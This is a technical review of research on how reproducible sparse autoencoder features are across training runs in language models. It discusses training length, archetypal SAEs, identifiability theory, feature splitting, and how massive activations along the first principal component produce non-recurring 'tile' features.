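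*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while decoder similarity is still within 1.5% of its chance value. A researcher who stopped training at that point would conclude that the features were arbitrary. Longer training made the decoders more similar, but agreement in when features were active and how they affected the output lagged behind. This suggests that matching rules based on decoders alone will reach a given level of agreement sooner than stricter rules.

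Liu found the same separation in three Pythia models. At layer 21 of Pythia-410M, dictionaries of very different sizes seemed at first to differ in reproducibility, but with enough training they all reached an average similarity of 4.3 to 4.7 times chance. Multiples of chance can mislead when comparing models with different numbers of dimensions. If these dictionaries held a few thousand features, chance in 1,024 dimensions would be a little over 0.1, and 4.5 times chance would be a similarity of about 0.5. This similarity is lower than in the arithmetic model, even though the multiple is larger.

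High agreement early in training can also come from the training procedure rather than from anything the SAEs have learned, as it did when Liu restarted latents that had stopped firing. Average similarity jumped to 0.888 at epoch 10, then fell below the level of SAEs trained without restarts.

Undertraining does not explain all the disagreement between dictionaries. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-2 activations using between 10 million and 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable features fell at first, then levelled off at about 8%. It was 10% in their main SAEs, which were trained on 1 billion tokens, so ten times as much training removed only about two percentage points. The stable share kept growing, but at a slowing rate. Paulo and Belrose trained their Pythia SAEs on 8 billion tokens, and those SAEs still shared only 42% of their features.

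Ghosh and colleagues found that few features from briefly trained SAEs matched a longer-trained reference. Both studies of long training affect how to interpret this result. Training on more tokens normally means both more varied data and more weight updates. Liu's SAEs trained repeatedly on the same data and their agreement still rose, so extra updates can raise agreement without new text.

### The training data

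Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, and Gerasimov and colleagues each used the same data in the same order for all their runs. This isolates the effect of the initial weights, but it doesn't show whether a recurring feature reflects the language model or the text. For example, a website's standard footer repeated thousands of times in the training set could produce the same feature in every run on that text, but in no run on a different collection of text.

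There is little direct evidence on how much the training text affects overlap. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Cho and colleagues, in *FaithfulSAE* (2025), argued that text from outside sources can be partly unfamiliar to the language model, and found that training SAEs on text generated by the model itself made features more stable across seeds. If activations on unfamiliar text have less regular structure, different runs could more easily learn different features from them. Paulo and Belrose saw low overlap on more than one dataset, but they changed the language model along with the dataset, so their results do not show how much the text contributes.

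A more demanding test would be to train SAEs for one language model on separate collections of text and count the features that recur across them. A high count would be better evidence of privileged directions than recurrence across seeds is, because a quirk of one dataset could not produce it. A low count would be hard to interpret, since features specific to one collection would not recur even if the network used them.

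### Methods that raise agreement

One of the simplest proposed changes to SAE training for making dictionaries more alike is to penalise large weights. Jedryszek and Crook added the sum of the squared encoder and decoder weights to the loss. They also fixed the length of each decoder vector at one, so in practice the penalty affected only the encoder. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, the proportion of live features that passed the strict rule across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%.

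The penalty also sharply reduced the number of live features. In the setting with 40 active latents, 1,699 of 16,384 remained. The number of shared features roughly doubled, from about 330 (2% of 16,384) to about 600 (35% of 1,699), so most of the rise in the percentage came from removing features that were not shared. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that an ordinary SAE with about 1,500 latents would learn largely the same features, but they did not test this.

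Their baseline was also unusually poor. Without the penalty, the average best cosine was at most 0.32, compared with about 0.19 expected by chance. Given Liu's results, the unpenalised SAEs may have been far from convergence. It would be useful to know whether the penalty still helps after much longer training.

Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, constrain the relation between a latent's two vectors. In standard SAEs many latents have an encoder vector eᵢ nearly at right angles to the decoder vector vᵢ, and such latents tend to be uninterpretable and to lack a counterpart in other SAEs. The new method requires eᵢ · vᵢ = 1 for every latent. It learns an unrestricted vector gᵢ and sets

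eᵢ = gᵢ + ((1 − gᵢ · vᵢ) / ‖vᵢ‖²) vᵢ

which adds just enough of the decoder direction to satisfy the constraint. The reason for choosing 1 is easiest to see for a single active latent with no offsets: if its input is vᵢ, its activation is eᵢ · vᵢ, and the reconstruction is exact only if this equals 1.

In Gemma-2-2B, dictionaries of 65,536 latents trained this way were closer to each other throughout training than standard dictionaries were. The method also improved reconstruction in most tests and nearly eliminated dead latents. A stronger constraint, which forces the encoder and decoder to be identical, also reduced dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

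Another approach is to select recurring features after training. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE, whereas one built from the least recurrent features did much worse. But during this training some of the selected features drifted toward directions that recur less often, so the reconstruction loss evidently does not always favour the most reproducible version of a feature.

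### The dispute over archetypal SAEs

Archetypal SAEs, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2025 for vision models, tie the dictionary to the data. They first group activations into clusters and take the cluster centres as fixed reference points, C. Each decoder vector must be a weighted average of these points:

D = WC

where D here has one decoder vector per row, and each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to one. A relaxed version lets each vector move a limited distance away from this average. Fel and colleagues reported much better agreement between runs and credited the constraint.

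In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung argue that the dictionaries agree across runs because they are identical before training starts. The clustering step gives the same centres every time, and W starts as the identity matrix, so each decoder vector begins at the same cluster centre in every run. The encoders start out different, but that difference can affect the decoders only through training. The ordinary SAEs in the comparison started with different random dictionaries.

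They distinguish two senses of "stability", agreement between runs at the end of training and convergence from different starting points, and call the second stabilisation. Only convergence shows that the data lead different runs toward the same features. To test for it, they gave archetypal SAEs random starting points and measured the average distance (one minus the cosine) from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run. After 50 million tokens on Pythia-160M, the distance was about 0.35 for archetypal SAEs and 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs, so the archetypal constraint had slowed convergence.

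By contrast, when two archetypal runs shared a starting point, the distance between them stayed at zero throughout training. Brzozowski and Chung conclude that agreement at the end of training largely reflects the shared start. They tested a limited range of models and make no claim about other benefits of archetypal SAEs, but the original comparison cannot support Fel and colleagues' explanation.

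Brzozowski and Chung raise a second problem, which is that a large average activation inflates cosine similarity. All cluster centres then point partly toward that average, even if they otherwise differ. In Pythia-160M, the mean cosine similarity between pairs of cluster centres fell from 0.362 to 0.002 when Brzozowski and Chung subtracted the average activation first. Fel and colleagues say they standardised their activations, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code.

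Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection, was initialized with the same random seed. They warn that the shared seed probably explains some of one study's success in matching features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2.

### Agreement that a method imposes

Agreement between training runs is evidence about the network only to the extent that the runs could have disagreed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary training finds a match for 90% of privileged directions and 10% of arbitrary ones. A match then multiplies the odds that a direction is privileged by nine. If a new method raises these rates to 95% and 80%, a match multiplies the odds by only about 1.2, even though a larger share of features match. Two SAEs trained with the same seed, data and settings would agree completely whatever the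 network was like, so their agreement is no evidence about it.

Training methods differ in how free they leave separate runs to learn different features. Marks and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs side by side and rewarded them for having similar features, so the runs were not independent. Shared cluster centres favour particular directions from the start. Aligned training links the encoder and decoder within one SAE but favours no direction over another, and each run still begins from its own random weights. If two such SAEs converge, the activations must be part of the reason. The better reconstruction also makes it less likely that the constraint forced both runs into the same poor description. The weight penalty does not favour a direction in advance either, but it leaves so few latents that a high sharing rate may reflect only the features that are easiest to find.

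Even when independently trained dictionaries agree on a feature without being forced to, their agreement does not show that the network uses it. Song and colleagues recommend that researchers report consistency when they develop, benchmark or share SAEs, but they also caution that a highly consistent dictionary can still give plausible, unfaithful explanations of the model.

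## Why dictionaries disagree

SAEs tackle an older statistical problem called dictionary learning, which is to recover a set of directions from data points that are each a sum of a few of them. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which this problem has only one answer. If SAEs and real activations met those conditions, dictionaries trained from different seeds would agree, so each condition that fails is a possible reason for the disagreement.

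### When only one dictionary fits

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, consider a dataset in which every example is a sum of at most k directions out of m. They call its sparse coding unique if all ways of writing the examples as such sums are the same apart from the order and scale of the directions. SAEs with unit-length decoder vectors can then differ only in order.

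The main condition depends on the spark of a dictionary, which is the smallest number of its directions that can cancel out in a weighted sum. If k is less than half the spark, no activation can have two different codes in that dictionary with at most k active features each. Subtracting one code from the other would give a set of at most 2k directions that cancel out, which is fewer than the spark allows. For directions chosen at random in 768 dimensions, the spark is 769, so the condition allows up to 384 active features.

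This determines the coefficients once the dictionary is known. Determining the dictionary itself also requires data in which the features appear in enough different combinations. Hillar and Sommer prove that k × C(m, k)² well-chosen examples are enough, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k directions from m. For a dictionary of 16,384 directions with 64 active, that is about 10³⁶³ examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice. For dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions, *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) cites results in which roughly r log r random examples are enough to recover r directions, or about 160,000 for r = 16,384. SAE dictionaries have many more directions than dimensions, so these results don't cover them.

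Real data also contain noise, so directions that almost cancel are a problem too. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, use a stronger condition called restricted isometry. It requires that for every sparse code z,

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

where D is the decoder and δ is small. If δ is zero, the directions in each small group are exactly orthogonal. Checking every possible group is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require this only for groups that arise from pairs of codes in the data. They prove that two SAEs that meet this condition, reconstruct almost every input closely and use their features in varied combinations must have nearly the same decoder vectors and activations. The remaining differences shrink to zero as the reconstruction error does.

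### Where real SAEs fall short

SAEs trained on language models break or strain most of these conditions:

- The activations must be sparse sums with little error. The TopK SAEs that Gerasimov and colleagues trained on GPT-2 with 64 active latents left about 11% of the variance unexplained.
- Small groups of directions must not cancel out. Nelson and colleagues cite a finding that SAE dictionaries often contain a direction and its near-opposite, because a latent's activation cannot be negative. An exactly opposite pair lowers the spark to 2, which removes the guarantee for every k.
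- Each feature must sometimes be active without any given other feature. If a model has features for music and for jazz, the second may never be active without the first.
- The SAE must have a suitable number of latents and a suitable L0, and nobody knows either number for a real model.
- Training must find a good solution. Even with a known dictionary, finding the best sparse code is computationally intractable in general, and an SAE approximates it with one linear map and a threshold.

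When a condition fails, a unique answer is no longer guaranteed, but it may still exist. An SAE can also have the correct directions but report the wrong activations. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, and the last two point in opposite directions. Those two mostly cancel, so a simplified SAE with the correct directions reports 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is perfect, but the weakest feature appears to be the strongest. Cui and colleagues guarantee full recovery only when features are so sparse that almost every input contains at most one.

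They also prove that the solution is unique in that extreme case, but their loss has no sparsity penalty, and a simple example suggests that the solution is unique only if the number of active latents is limited in some way. Suppose four features point north, south, east and west in a plane, and only one is active at a time. A ReLU SAE with latents pointing north-east, south-west, north-west and south-east reconstructs every input exactly, as does one with latents in the true directions, so both dictionaries have the same reconstruction loss. But the rotated dictionary needs two active latents for each input, so a TopK SAE limited to one active latent would have a lower loss with the true directions.

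Nelson and colleagues tried to fix the violations one at a time. They let activations be negative, then added a penalty that encourages restricted isometry, then replaced the encoder with one that refines its output over five steps. They trained each version from several seeds on synthetic data with 4,096 known directions in 768 dimensions and on layer 12 of Pythia-160M. The table gives the average cosine similarity of matched decoder vectors and then the overlap between the sets of active latents (the number in both sets divided by the number in either).

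| SAE | Synthetic: similarity | Synthetic: overlap | Pythia: similarity | Pythia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| With negative activations | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| With isometry penalty as well | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| With five-step encoder as well | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

On synthetic data, the repairs almost eliminated disagreement. Part of the gain from allowing negative activations comes from how the data were designed, since the synthetic features took both positive and negative values and an ordinary TopK SAE with 4,096 latents cannot represent both signs of all of them. In Pythia, allowing negative activations also increased agreement, but the five-step encoder gave the lowest reconstruction error and the least agreement. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to optimisation difficulties. Another possibility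 is that Pythia's activations are not sparse sums of 4,096 directions, in which case a more flexible encoder may find more ways to approximate them.

The Pythia results also show that similar dictionaries can describe the same token differently. Each SAE has 40 active latents, so an overlap of 0.398 means that two TopK SAEs share only about 23. Nelson and colleagues prove that even identical dictionaries can leave the codes undetermined. For example, if v₁ + v₂ = v₃ + v₄, an SAE could describe the same activation with either pair.

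### Recovering known features

Synthetic data can show whether SAEs find a true dictionary when one exists. Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions and built each activation from 20 of them on average, with strengths that varied around 1. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. For each true feature, they found the decoder vector with the highest cosine similarity to it.

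In one version of the test, every feature was equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of the features. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs (a design that trains nested dictionaries of increasing size) explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. BatchTopK, for example, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a similarity above 0.8. In the other version, some features were thousands of times as common as others, as in real models. All four SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered 7 to 9%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

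TopK's success shows that the data determined the directions, at least when all features were equally common. The other designs learned different dictionaries that still reconstructed the data fairly well. Two SAEs of one of these designs, trained with different seeds, would probably share few features even though a true dictionary exists. Low overlap between seeds is therefore not evidence that a network has no true features.

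Korznikov and colleagues argue that a realistic test would be harder, because their features were independent and real ones are correlated. But their test may be too hard in another respect. With 20 active features in 100 dimensions, interference on an inactive feature is typically about half the strength of an active one. A simple read-off would give roughly 50 inactive features a value above 1, which is more than the number of active features. With 64 of 16,384 random features active in 768 dimensions, fewer than ten inactive features would reach that value. The comparison is rough, because the number of active features in a real model could be much larger than the L0 that researchers choose.

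Korznikov and colleagues also used SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered the features best. With 20 active latents, the average best similarity was 0.644 for TopK and between 0.309 and 0.441 for the other methods. They doubt that this advantage carries over to language models, where TopK SAEs did not clearly beat versions with frozen random components. TopK was also less reproducible in GPT-2 than ReLU with an L1 penalty, so the method that best recovers synthetic features does not necessarily give the most consistent features in a real model.

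### Too few or too many active latents

Korznikov and colleagues cite *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) as evidence that SAEs are sensitive to their settings. In that paper, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE with the wrong L0 learns incorrect features that mix the true ones. A two-feature example shows how this can happen.

Suppose two features, f₁ and f₂, are at right angles and have strength 1 whenever they occur. Half the inputs contain f₁ alone and the other half contain both. An SAE has two latents but can activate only one per input. If its decoder vectors are f₁ and f₂, it misses one feature on half the inputs. If they are f₁ and (f₁ + f₂)/√2, it reconstructs every input exactly. The second pair is the best solution under this limit, so SAEs with different seeds should all learn the mixed direction. Setting L0, the number of active latents per input, too low can therefore make SAEs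 consistently learn directions that are not the true features.

When L0 is too high, by contrast, reconstruction error no longer favours the true directions. Suppose f₁ and f₂ never occur together, but the SAE may activate two latents per input. If f₁ points at 0 degrees and f₂ at 90, decoder vectors at −10 and 100 degrees reconstruct both exactly, as do many other pairs. SAEs trained from different seeds can therefore learn different directions.

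In GPT-2, the share of unstable TopK features rose as Gerasimov and colleagues allowed more latents to be active. They suggest that a tighter limit leaves runs with different seeds less freedom to diverge, as in the example. But on SynthSAEBench, raising the number of active latents from 20 to 100 brought all four SAE designs closer to the true features, with TopK's average similarity rising from 0.644 to 0.825. So the setting that produces the most reproducible features may not produce the most accurate ones.

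### Different directions for the same subspace

Some disagreement may come from concepts that have more than one dimension. Suppose a model represents the time of day as a position on a circle in a plane. One SAE covers the plane with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another uses 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each direction is 60 degrees from the nearest ones in the other SAE, a cosine similarity of 0.5. No features match at the 0.7 threshold, even though both SAEs cover the same plane.

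The two dictionaries can also work equally well. To reconstruct a point of length 1 at 30 degrees, the first SAE uses its 0-degree direction at strength 1.155 and its 120-degree direction at 0.577. The second uses its 60-degree and 300-degree directions at the same two strengths. Both activate two latents and have the same L1 penalty. If the data spread evenly around the circle, the dictionaries score equally under either loss function. Identifiability theory gives no basis for choosing between them either, because any three directions in a plane are linearly dependent. The spark is therefore at most 3, and the guarantee holds only for inputs with one active feature.

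According to Gerasimov and colleagues, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla et al., 2026) argues that a multidimensional concept can have several valid SAE bases, so we should expect features to depend on the seed.

The 60-degree offset is the worst case for three directions. A cosine of 0.7 allows a match within about 46 degrees, so if the second SAE's directions are rotated at random, any given direction in the plane has a match 76% of the time. With four evenly spaced directions, there is always a match. Ambiguity within a plane should therefore make features recur in some runs and not others. For features to almost never recur, the ambiguous subspace needs more dimensions and relatively few latents to cover them.

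To test whether this kind of ambiguity could explain unstable features, Gerasimov and colleagues built a synthetic dictionary in 32 dimensions. It had 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a plane, and each activation was the sum of eight features. The 80 general features reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions, while the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time.

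That rate is lower than rotation within the plane would produce if each SAE had placed three evenly spaced directions there. Some SAEs may have covered the plane with fewer latents, or the latents may have mixed in directions from outside it. The subspaces learned from different seeds still resembled each other more than random subspaces would.

The data also contained information about the individual true features in the plane that the SAEs had failed to use. Gerasimov and colleagues selected inputs on which exactly one unstable latent was active, subtracted the contribution of the other latents, and clustered the remaining vectors. The cluster centres were much closer to the true features than the SAE's own directions had been. The method requires knowing how many features lie in the plane, and Gerasimov and colleagues present it as a diagnostic, not as a way to train SAEs.

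For GPT-2, they measured how many dimensions the stable and unstable features occupy, using a statistic called effective rank. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the singular values of a matrix of decoder vectors, and pₖ is σₖ divided by their sum, then

effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

Vectors spread equally over r dimensions have an effective rank of r. With equal numbers of features in each set, the effective rank was about 620 of 768 dimensions for stable features and between 450 and 500 for unstable ones. Unstable features therefore spread over fewer dimensions, but still more than half of the 768. This result does not identify individual concepts that fill a plane or another small subspace.

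Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the leading dimensions of one SAE's unstable features captured nearly as much of a second SAE's unstable features as the second SAE's own leading dimensions did. A linear classifier trained to recognise one SAE's unstable features from their decoder vectors worked almost as well on other SAEs. The region that contains unstable features is therefore reproducible, even though the individual features are not.

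We would expect this if each seed picked different directions within a shared subspace, but other explanations are possible. Two sets of random vectors drawn with the same covariance also share their leading dimensions, even though no vector in one set corresponds to a combination of a few vectors in the other. A stricter test would be to find small groups of features that span the same subspace in both dictionaries and compare their agreement with that of covariance-matched random groups. Gerasimov and colleagues say their results show one possible mechanism and do not prove that it produces every unstable feature.

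### Larger dictionaries

Dictionaries also disagree because they differ in size. When researchers enlarge an SAE, a broad feature often splits into narrower ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues argue that no dictionary size yields a definitive set of features. Larger SAEs also add features that smaller ones lack, and individual features can decompose further. On this view, whether a feature counts as one of the network's basic units depends on the SAE's size.

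Peng and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion. They prove that if a true dictionary exists, an SAE too small for it should still recover the most common features, and larger SAEs should recover more. The theorem requires a suitable L0, near-optimal loss and sufficiently varied data. It guarantees recovery only for features that occur much more often than all the features beyond the SAE's capacity combined. If the frequency of the i-th most common feature were proportional to 1/i², the number of features guaranteed would grow only as the square root of the SAE's dictionary size. In simulations, SAEs recovered far more features than the theorem guarantees.

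To test the theory, Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn whole texts into vectors. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a match of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE, so feature splitting does not replace most of a small dictionary. But those directions would make up only about 2% of the largest dictionary, so the result provides little evidence about whether its other features would persist in even larger SAEs.

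They also compared SAEs trained on different collections of text. Depending on the pair, between 26% and 59% of features matched, compared with at most 15% and typically about 1% of principal components. Some pairs of collections overlapped, but others did not, such as the Wikipedia-based datasets and the remaining datasets. This is stronger evidence than agreement between seeds on the same text, but it comes from text-embedding models and may not apply to the residual stream of a language model.

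Their analysis of splitting supports the idea that L0 is part of the cause. A 512-latent SAE had a feature for the prefix "a" that was active on 88% to 100% of inputs in four subgroups, such as those starting with "ab" or "ap". In a 2,048-latent SAE, the corresponding feature was active on all the "ah" inputs but on 24% to 39% of inputs in the other three subgroups. Each of those three had its own latent, which combined a direction for the specific prefix with some of the general "a" direction. The general feature recovered in the largest SAEs.

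The drop and recovery disappeared when Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs the same number of active latents as the largest. A tight limit on active latents favours merging a general feature with a specific one, since one latent can then represent both. On this account, some of the splitting that looks like evidence against fixed units is a side effect of the sparsity setting.

Peng and colleagues call such merged directions molecules and the true features atoms. One latent in a 4,096-latent SAE responded both to mathematical transformations and to the Transformers film franchise. They could write it as a combination of more specific features from the largest SAE. But this analysis treats the largest SAE's features as stand-ins for the atoms. Leask and colleagues object that those features might also decompose, and only still larger dictionaries or an independent test could settle that.

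Hierarchies also create an ambiguity that more latents would not remove. Suppose a parent feature with direction p and strength a is active whenever its child, with direction c and strength b, is active. For any positive λ,

ap + bc = (a + λb)p + b(c − λp)

Each latent on the right-hand side is active on exactly the same inputs as before, so the number of latents used on each input is also unchanged. Only the child's direction and the parent's strength differ. If p and c are orthogonal unit vectors, any λ above about 1.02 rotates the child far enough to fail the 0.7 threshold. Two SAEs could therefore learn jazz features that are active on exactly the same inputs but point in different directions. Accordingly, Peng and colleagues promise to recover which inputs activate hierarchical features, but not the features' directions.

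### What the explanations imply for a single direction

Undertraining explains only part of the disagreement, since most of the unstable features in GPT-2 dictionaries remained even after much longer training. When undertraining is the cause, a feature's failure to recur across dictionaries is no evidence either way about whether its direction is privileged in the network.

SAEs' failure to find rare features probably matters more. SAEs recover common features first in Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data and in Peng and colleagues' theory, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features in GPT-2 are active less than half as often as stable ones. If this explanation is right, most dictionaries may miss a rare direction that the network uses, and the latents that don't recur may be arbitrary mixtures of several such directions. Poor recurrence would then be a reason to distrust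 a particular latent, but not to conclude that the network has no privileged direction nearby.

When the ambiguity is within a subspace, there may be no better direction to find. If a concept fills a plane evenly, the plane can matter to the network even though no direction within it matters more than the others. Researchers should then measure the effect of the whole subspace, and can expect directions between an SAE's features to influence the output about as much as the features do. Geometry alone cannot establish that all directions in a plane matter equally. As the synthetic test showed, a plane could still contain special directions if the activations in it form a few separate clusters.

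Feature splitting and hierarchy make it harder to tell which direction is privileged. The network might use both a broad feature and its narrower versions, in which case a dictionary that contains only one level would still be partly right. A direction that persists across dictionary sizes and L0 values is more plausibly privileged than one that appears at a single setting. For a narrower feature, when it activates may be better evidence than its decoder vector.

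The most sceptical explanation is that activations have no true sparse dictionary. About half of GPT-2's features recur in nearly every run, so training does not produce arbitrary directions. This does not refute the sceptical explanation, however, because principal components recur too. Peng and colleagues found matches across separate text collections, which makes an explanation based only on the dataset less likely. The matches do not show whether the same directions have a distinctive effect on what a model computes.

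## Whether recurring features matter more to the loss

If a direction is privileged in a network, SAEs trained from different seeds should tend to find it, and removing it should worsen the network's predictions. The features that recur most often should therefore matter most to the loss. Two studies each measured both how often features recurred and how much damage removing them did, and their results seem to conflict. Recurring features mattered more in one study, but in the other, the features whose removal did the most damage almost never recurred.

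### Masking stable and unstable features

Gerasimov and colleagues compared the stable features in their GPT-2 dictionary, which reappear in nearly every run, with the unstable ones, which reappear in almost none. They set randomly chosen groups of each type to zero and measured how much variance the SAE still explained. They also replaced the model's residual stream with the resulting reconstruction and measured the next-token loss. They zeroed four unstable features for every stable one because unstable features are active less often. They repeated each comparison with ten random draws.

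Masking stable features lowered the explained variance and raised the loss far more than masking unstable ones. Masking even large numbers of unstable features barely changed the explained variance and raised the loss only modestly. Stable features fire more often, but each comparison masked four unstable features for every stable one, so the unstable group accounted for about 1.6 times as many activations.

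However, the ratio does not account for differences in activation strength between the groups. Very strong activations are more common among stable features, and the damage from a small perturbation grows roughly with the square of its length. If stable features were on average 28% stronger when active, ablating either group would remove about the same total squared activation. Part of the gap may therefore reflect the size of the activations rather than the model's sensitivity to the directions.

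The effect on explained variance is also less surprising than the effect on the loss. SAE training minimises squared error, so it is likely to find a direction that explains a lot of variance whatever the seed. In line with this, Gerasimov and colleagues built a dictionary from the least recurrent features, and after brief tuning it explained less variance than an SAE trained from random weights for the same time. SAE training does not use the language model's loss, so the effect on the loss is more independent evidence.

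Unstable features also respond more to spelling and stable ones more to phrases, although both groups contain some features active on only a few distinct tokens and others active on many. Automatic descriptions that perfectly predicted when a feature would be active were 4.5 times as common for stable features. An unstable feature for words that begin with "Tor" may help the model finish a word, while a stable feature for "no longer" responds to a phrase that affects the meaning of a whole sentence. This difference in what the features respond to could explain some of the difference in loss, but the masking experiment did not test that explanation.

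### The most damaging features

Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ranked individual features instead of sampling groups. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten language models. They then ablated one feature at a time and measured its importance by how much the loss rose above that of the full SAE reconstruction. They compared the share of the 50 most important features that had a match in another seed's dictionary with the share of all features that did.

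In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, the paper reports that only 5 to 11% of the top 50 features had a match in another run, compared with 47 to 63% of the whole dictionary. Its detailed results for the same five models give a range of 4 to 13% for the top 50. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match, whereas about 27 would have had none if the 50 had been chosen at random. Ranking features by KL divergence or matching them one to one hardly changed the result.

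Delisle and Tan attribute this to the way SAEs represent a single unusual direction. Without that explanation, it would look like strong evidence against privileged directions, because it would suggest that the features a model depends on most arise by chance from the random seed.

### How one direction becomes many features

In many language models, early feedforward layers write extremely large values into a few coordinates at a few tokens, often including the first token of a text. These massive activations create attention sinks, which are tokens that receive much of the model's attention mostly regardless of their content. A few such tokens can account for most of the variance in activations. In the middle layers of the ten models, the first principal component (PC1) accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance.

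An SAE has to reconstruct PC1 accurately to achieve a low error, but the TopK loss does not determine which features it uses. Suppose that a token's activation has length 1,000 and lies exactly along PC1, whose unit vector is p. One feature pointing along p can reconstruct it. So can two features that lie 60 degrees from p on opposite sides:

v₁ = 0.5p + 0.866u

v₂ = 0.5p − 0.866u

Here u is any unit vector at right angles to p. When both features have a strength of 1,000, their components along p add up to 1,000p and their components along u cancel. TopK limits only the number of active features, so it favours neither solution as long as no more than 64 features are active.

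An SAE with a different seed can do the same with another vector, u′, at right angles to both p and u. Its two features have a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with v₁ and v₂, so none of them match at the 0.7 threshold, even though both SAEs reconstruct the activation exactly. This ambiguity is more extreme than the one within a plane, because the SAEs have only one direction in common, PC1, and build it from features whose other components can point almost anywhere.

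Ablating v₁ leaves 500p − 866u. The activation loses half of its PC1 component and gains a component of length 866 along u, so three-quarters of the squared error lies outside PC1. The new component is more than ten times as long as the typical distance between two GPT-2 activations at the same layer, which is about 82. If we ablate both features, the error along u disappears and only the PC1 component is missing. The error from ablating one feature grows as the features point further from PC1. At 80 degrees, ablating one feature produces more than eight times as much squared error as ablating both.

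Delisle and Tan call the features that jointly rebuild PC1 tiles. They identify them by their squared cosine with PC1, which is 0.25 in the example above:

- Features with a squared cosine below about 0.01 recur at the normal rate for the dictionary.
- Tiles have intermediate values. Each dictionary contains 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of its live features, and at most 2.6% of them have a match in another seed.
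- Features with a squared cosine of at least 0.6 recur in every run, but five of the ten dictionaries contain none.

Real SAEs use many more than two tiles at once. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features had a squared cosine of at least 0.01 with PC1.

### Tests of the explanation

If broken cancellation causes the damage, most of it should come from the part of a feature that lies outside PC1. To test this, Delisle and Tan split the contribution of each top-50 feature into a component along PC1 and a component at right angles to it, then removed one component at a time. Removing only the part outside PC1 reproduced 88 to 100% of the average damage in GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Across nine models, the range was 71 to 107%. The figure can exceed 100% because the two components' effects on the loss are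 not additive.

The explanation also predicts that ablating the features together will have a different effect, because their cancelling components would disappear at the same time. When Delisle and Tan ablated the top 50 features in Qwen-2.5-7B one at a time, removing just the PC1 components caused only about 5% as much damage as removing the whole features. When they ablated all 50 at once, removing just the PC1 components caused 78% as much damage. The features' most important joint contribution was therefore PC1, which the individual ablations did not reveal.

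They also measured cancellation directly in the activations. For features more closely aligned with PC1 than usual, they added up the squared lengths of the separate contributions outside PC1 and divided by the squared length of their sum. This ratio is about 1 when the contributions neither cancel nor reinforce. It was between 0.89 and 0.99 for random groups of features, but 1.93 for the aligned features in Gemma-2-9B and 457 for those in Qwen-2.5-7B.

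In another test, on GPT-2, Delisle and Tan initialised one decoder vector along PC1 and let training move it from there. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to one, and the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 5.5% to 68%, but reconstruction became somewhat worse.

PC1 itself meets both requirements for a privileged direction much better than the tiles do. It is reproducible, and some models depend on it heavily. Replacing the PC1 component with its average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's loss from 2.58 to 8.44, while doing the same to random directions left it at about 2.59. In GPT-2, the loss rose from 3.93 to 4.73, but it stayed at 3.93 when the component was replaced with its average at the same token position. GPT-2's loss therefore depends on PC1 having its large value at the right position, but hardly on how PC1 varies between texts. In both models, the SAE spreads a single influential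 direction over dozens of features that do not recur.

### Correcting for PC1

Adding an L1 penalty to the TopK loss makes the choice between solutions less arbitrary. In the example, one feature along PC1 needs a strength of 1,000, while the two tiles need a combined strength of 2,000, so the penalty favours the aligned feature. In GPT-2, a penalty coefficient of 0.3 raised the share of top-50 features with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%. The number of active features and the reconstruction error changed by less than 1%.

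With the penalty, the number of features partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,307 per dictionary, so the penalty did not simply replace the tiles with one feature. These features still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them now had a match in other runs, up from 3%. The penalty seems to have led different seeds to similar partly aligned features, which the two-feature example does not predict. Its effect also depends on the training setup. In a separate set of GPT-2 runs, the same coefficient left only 53 live features, which explained none of the variance outside PC1.

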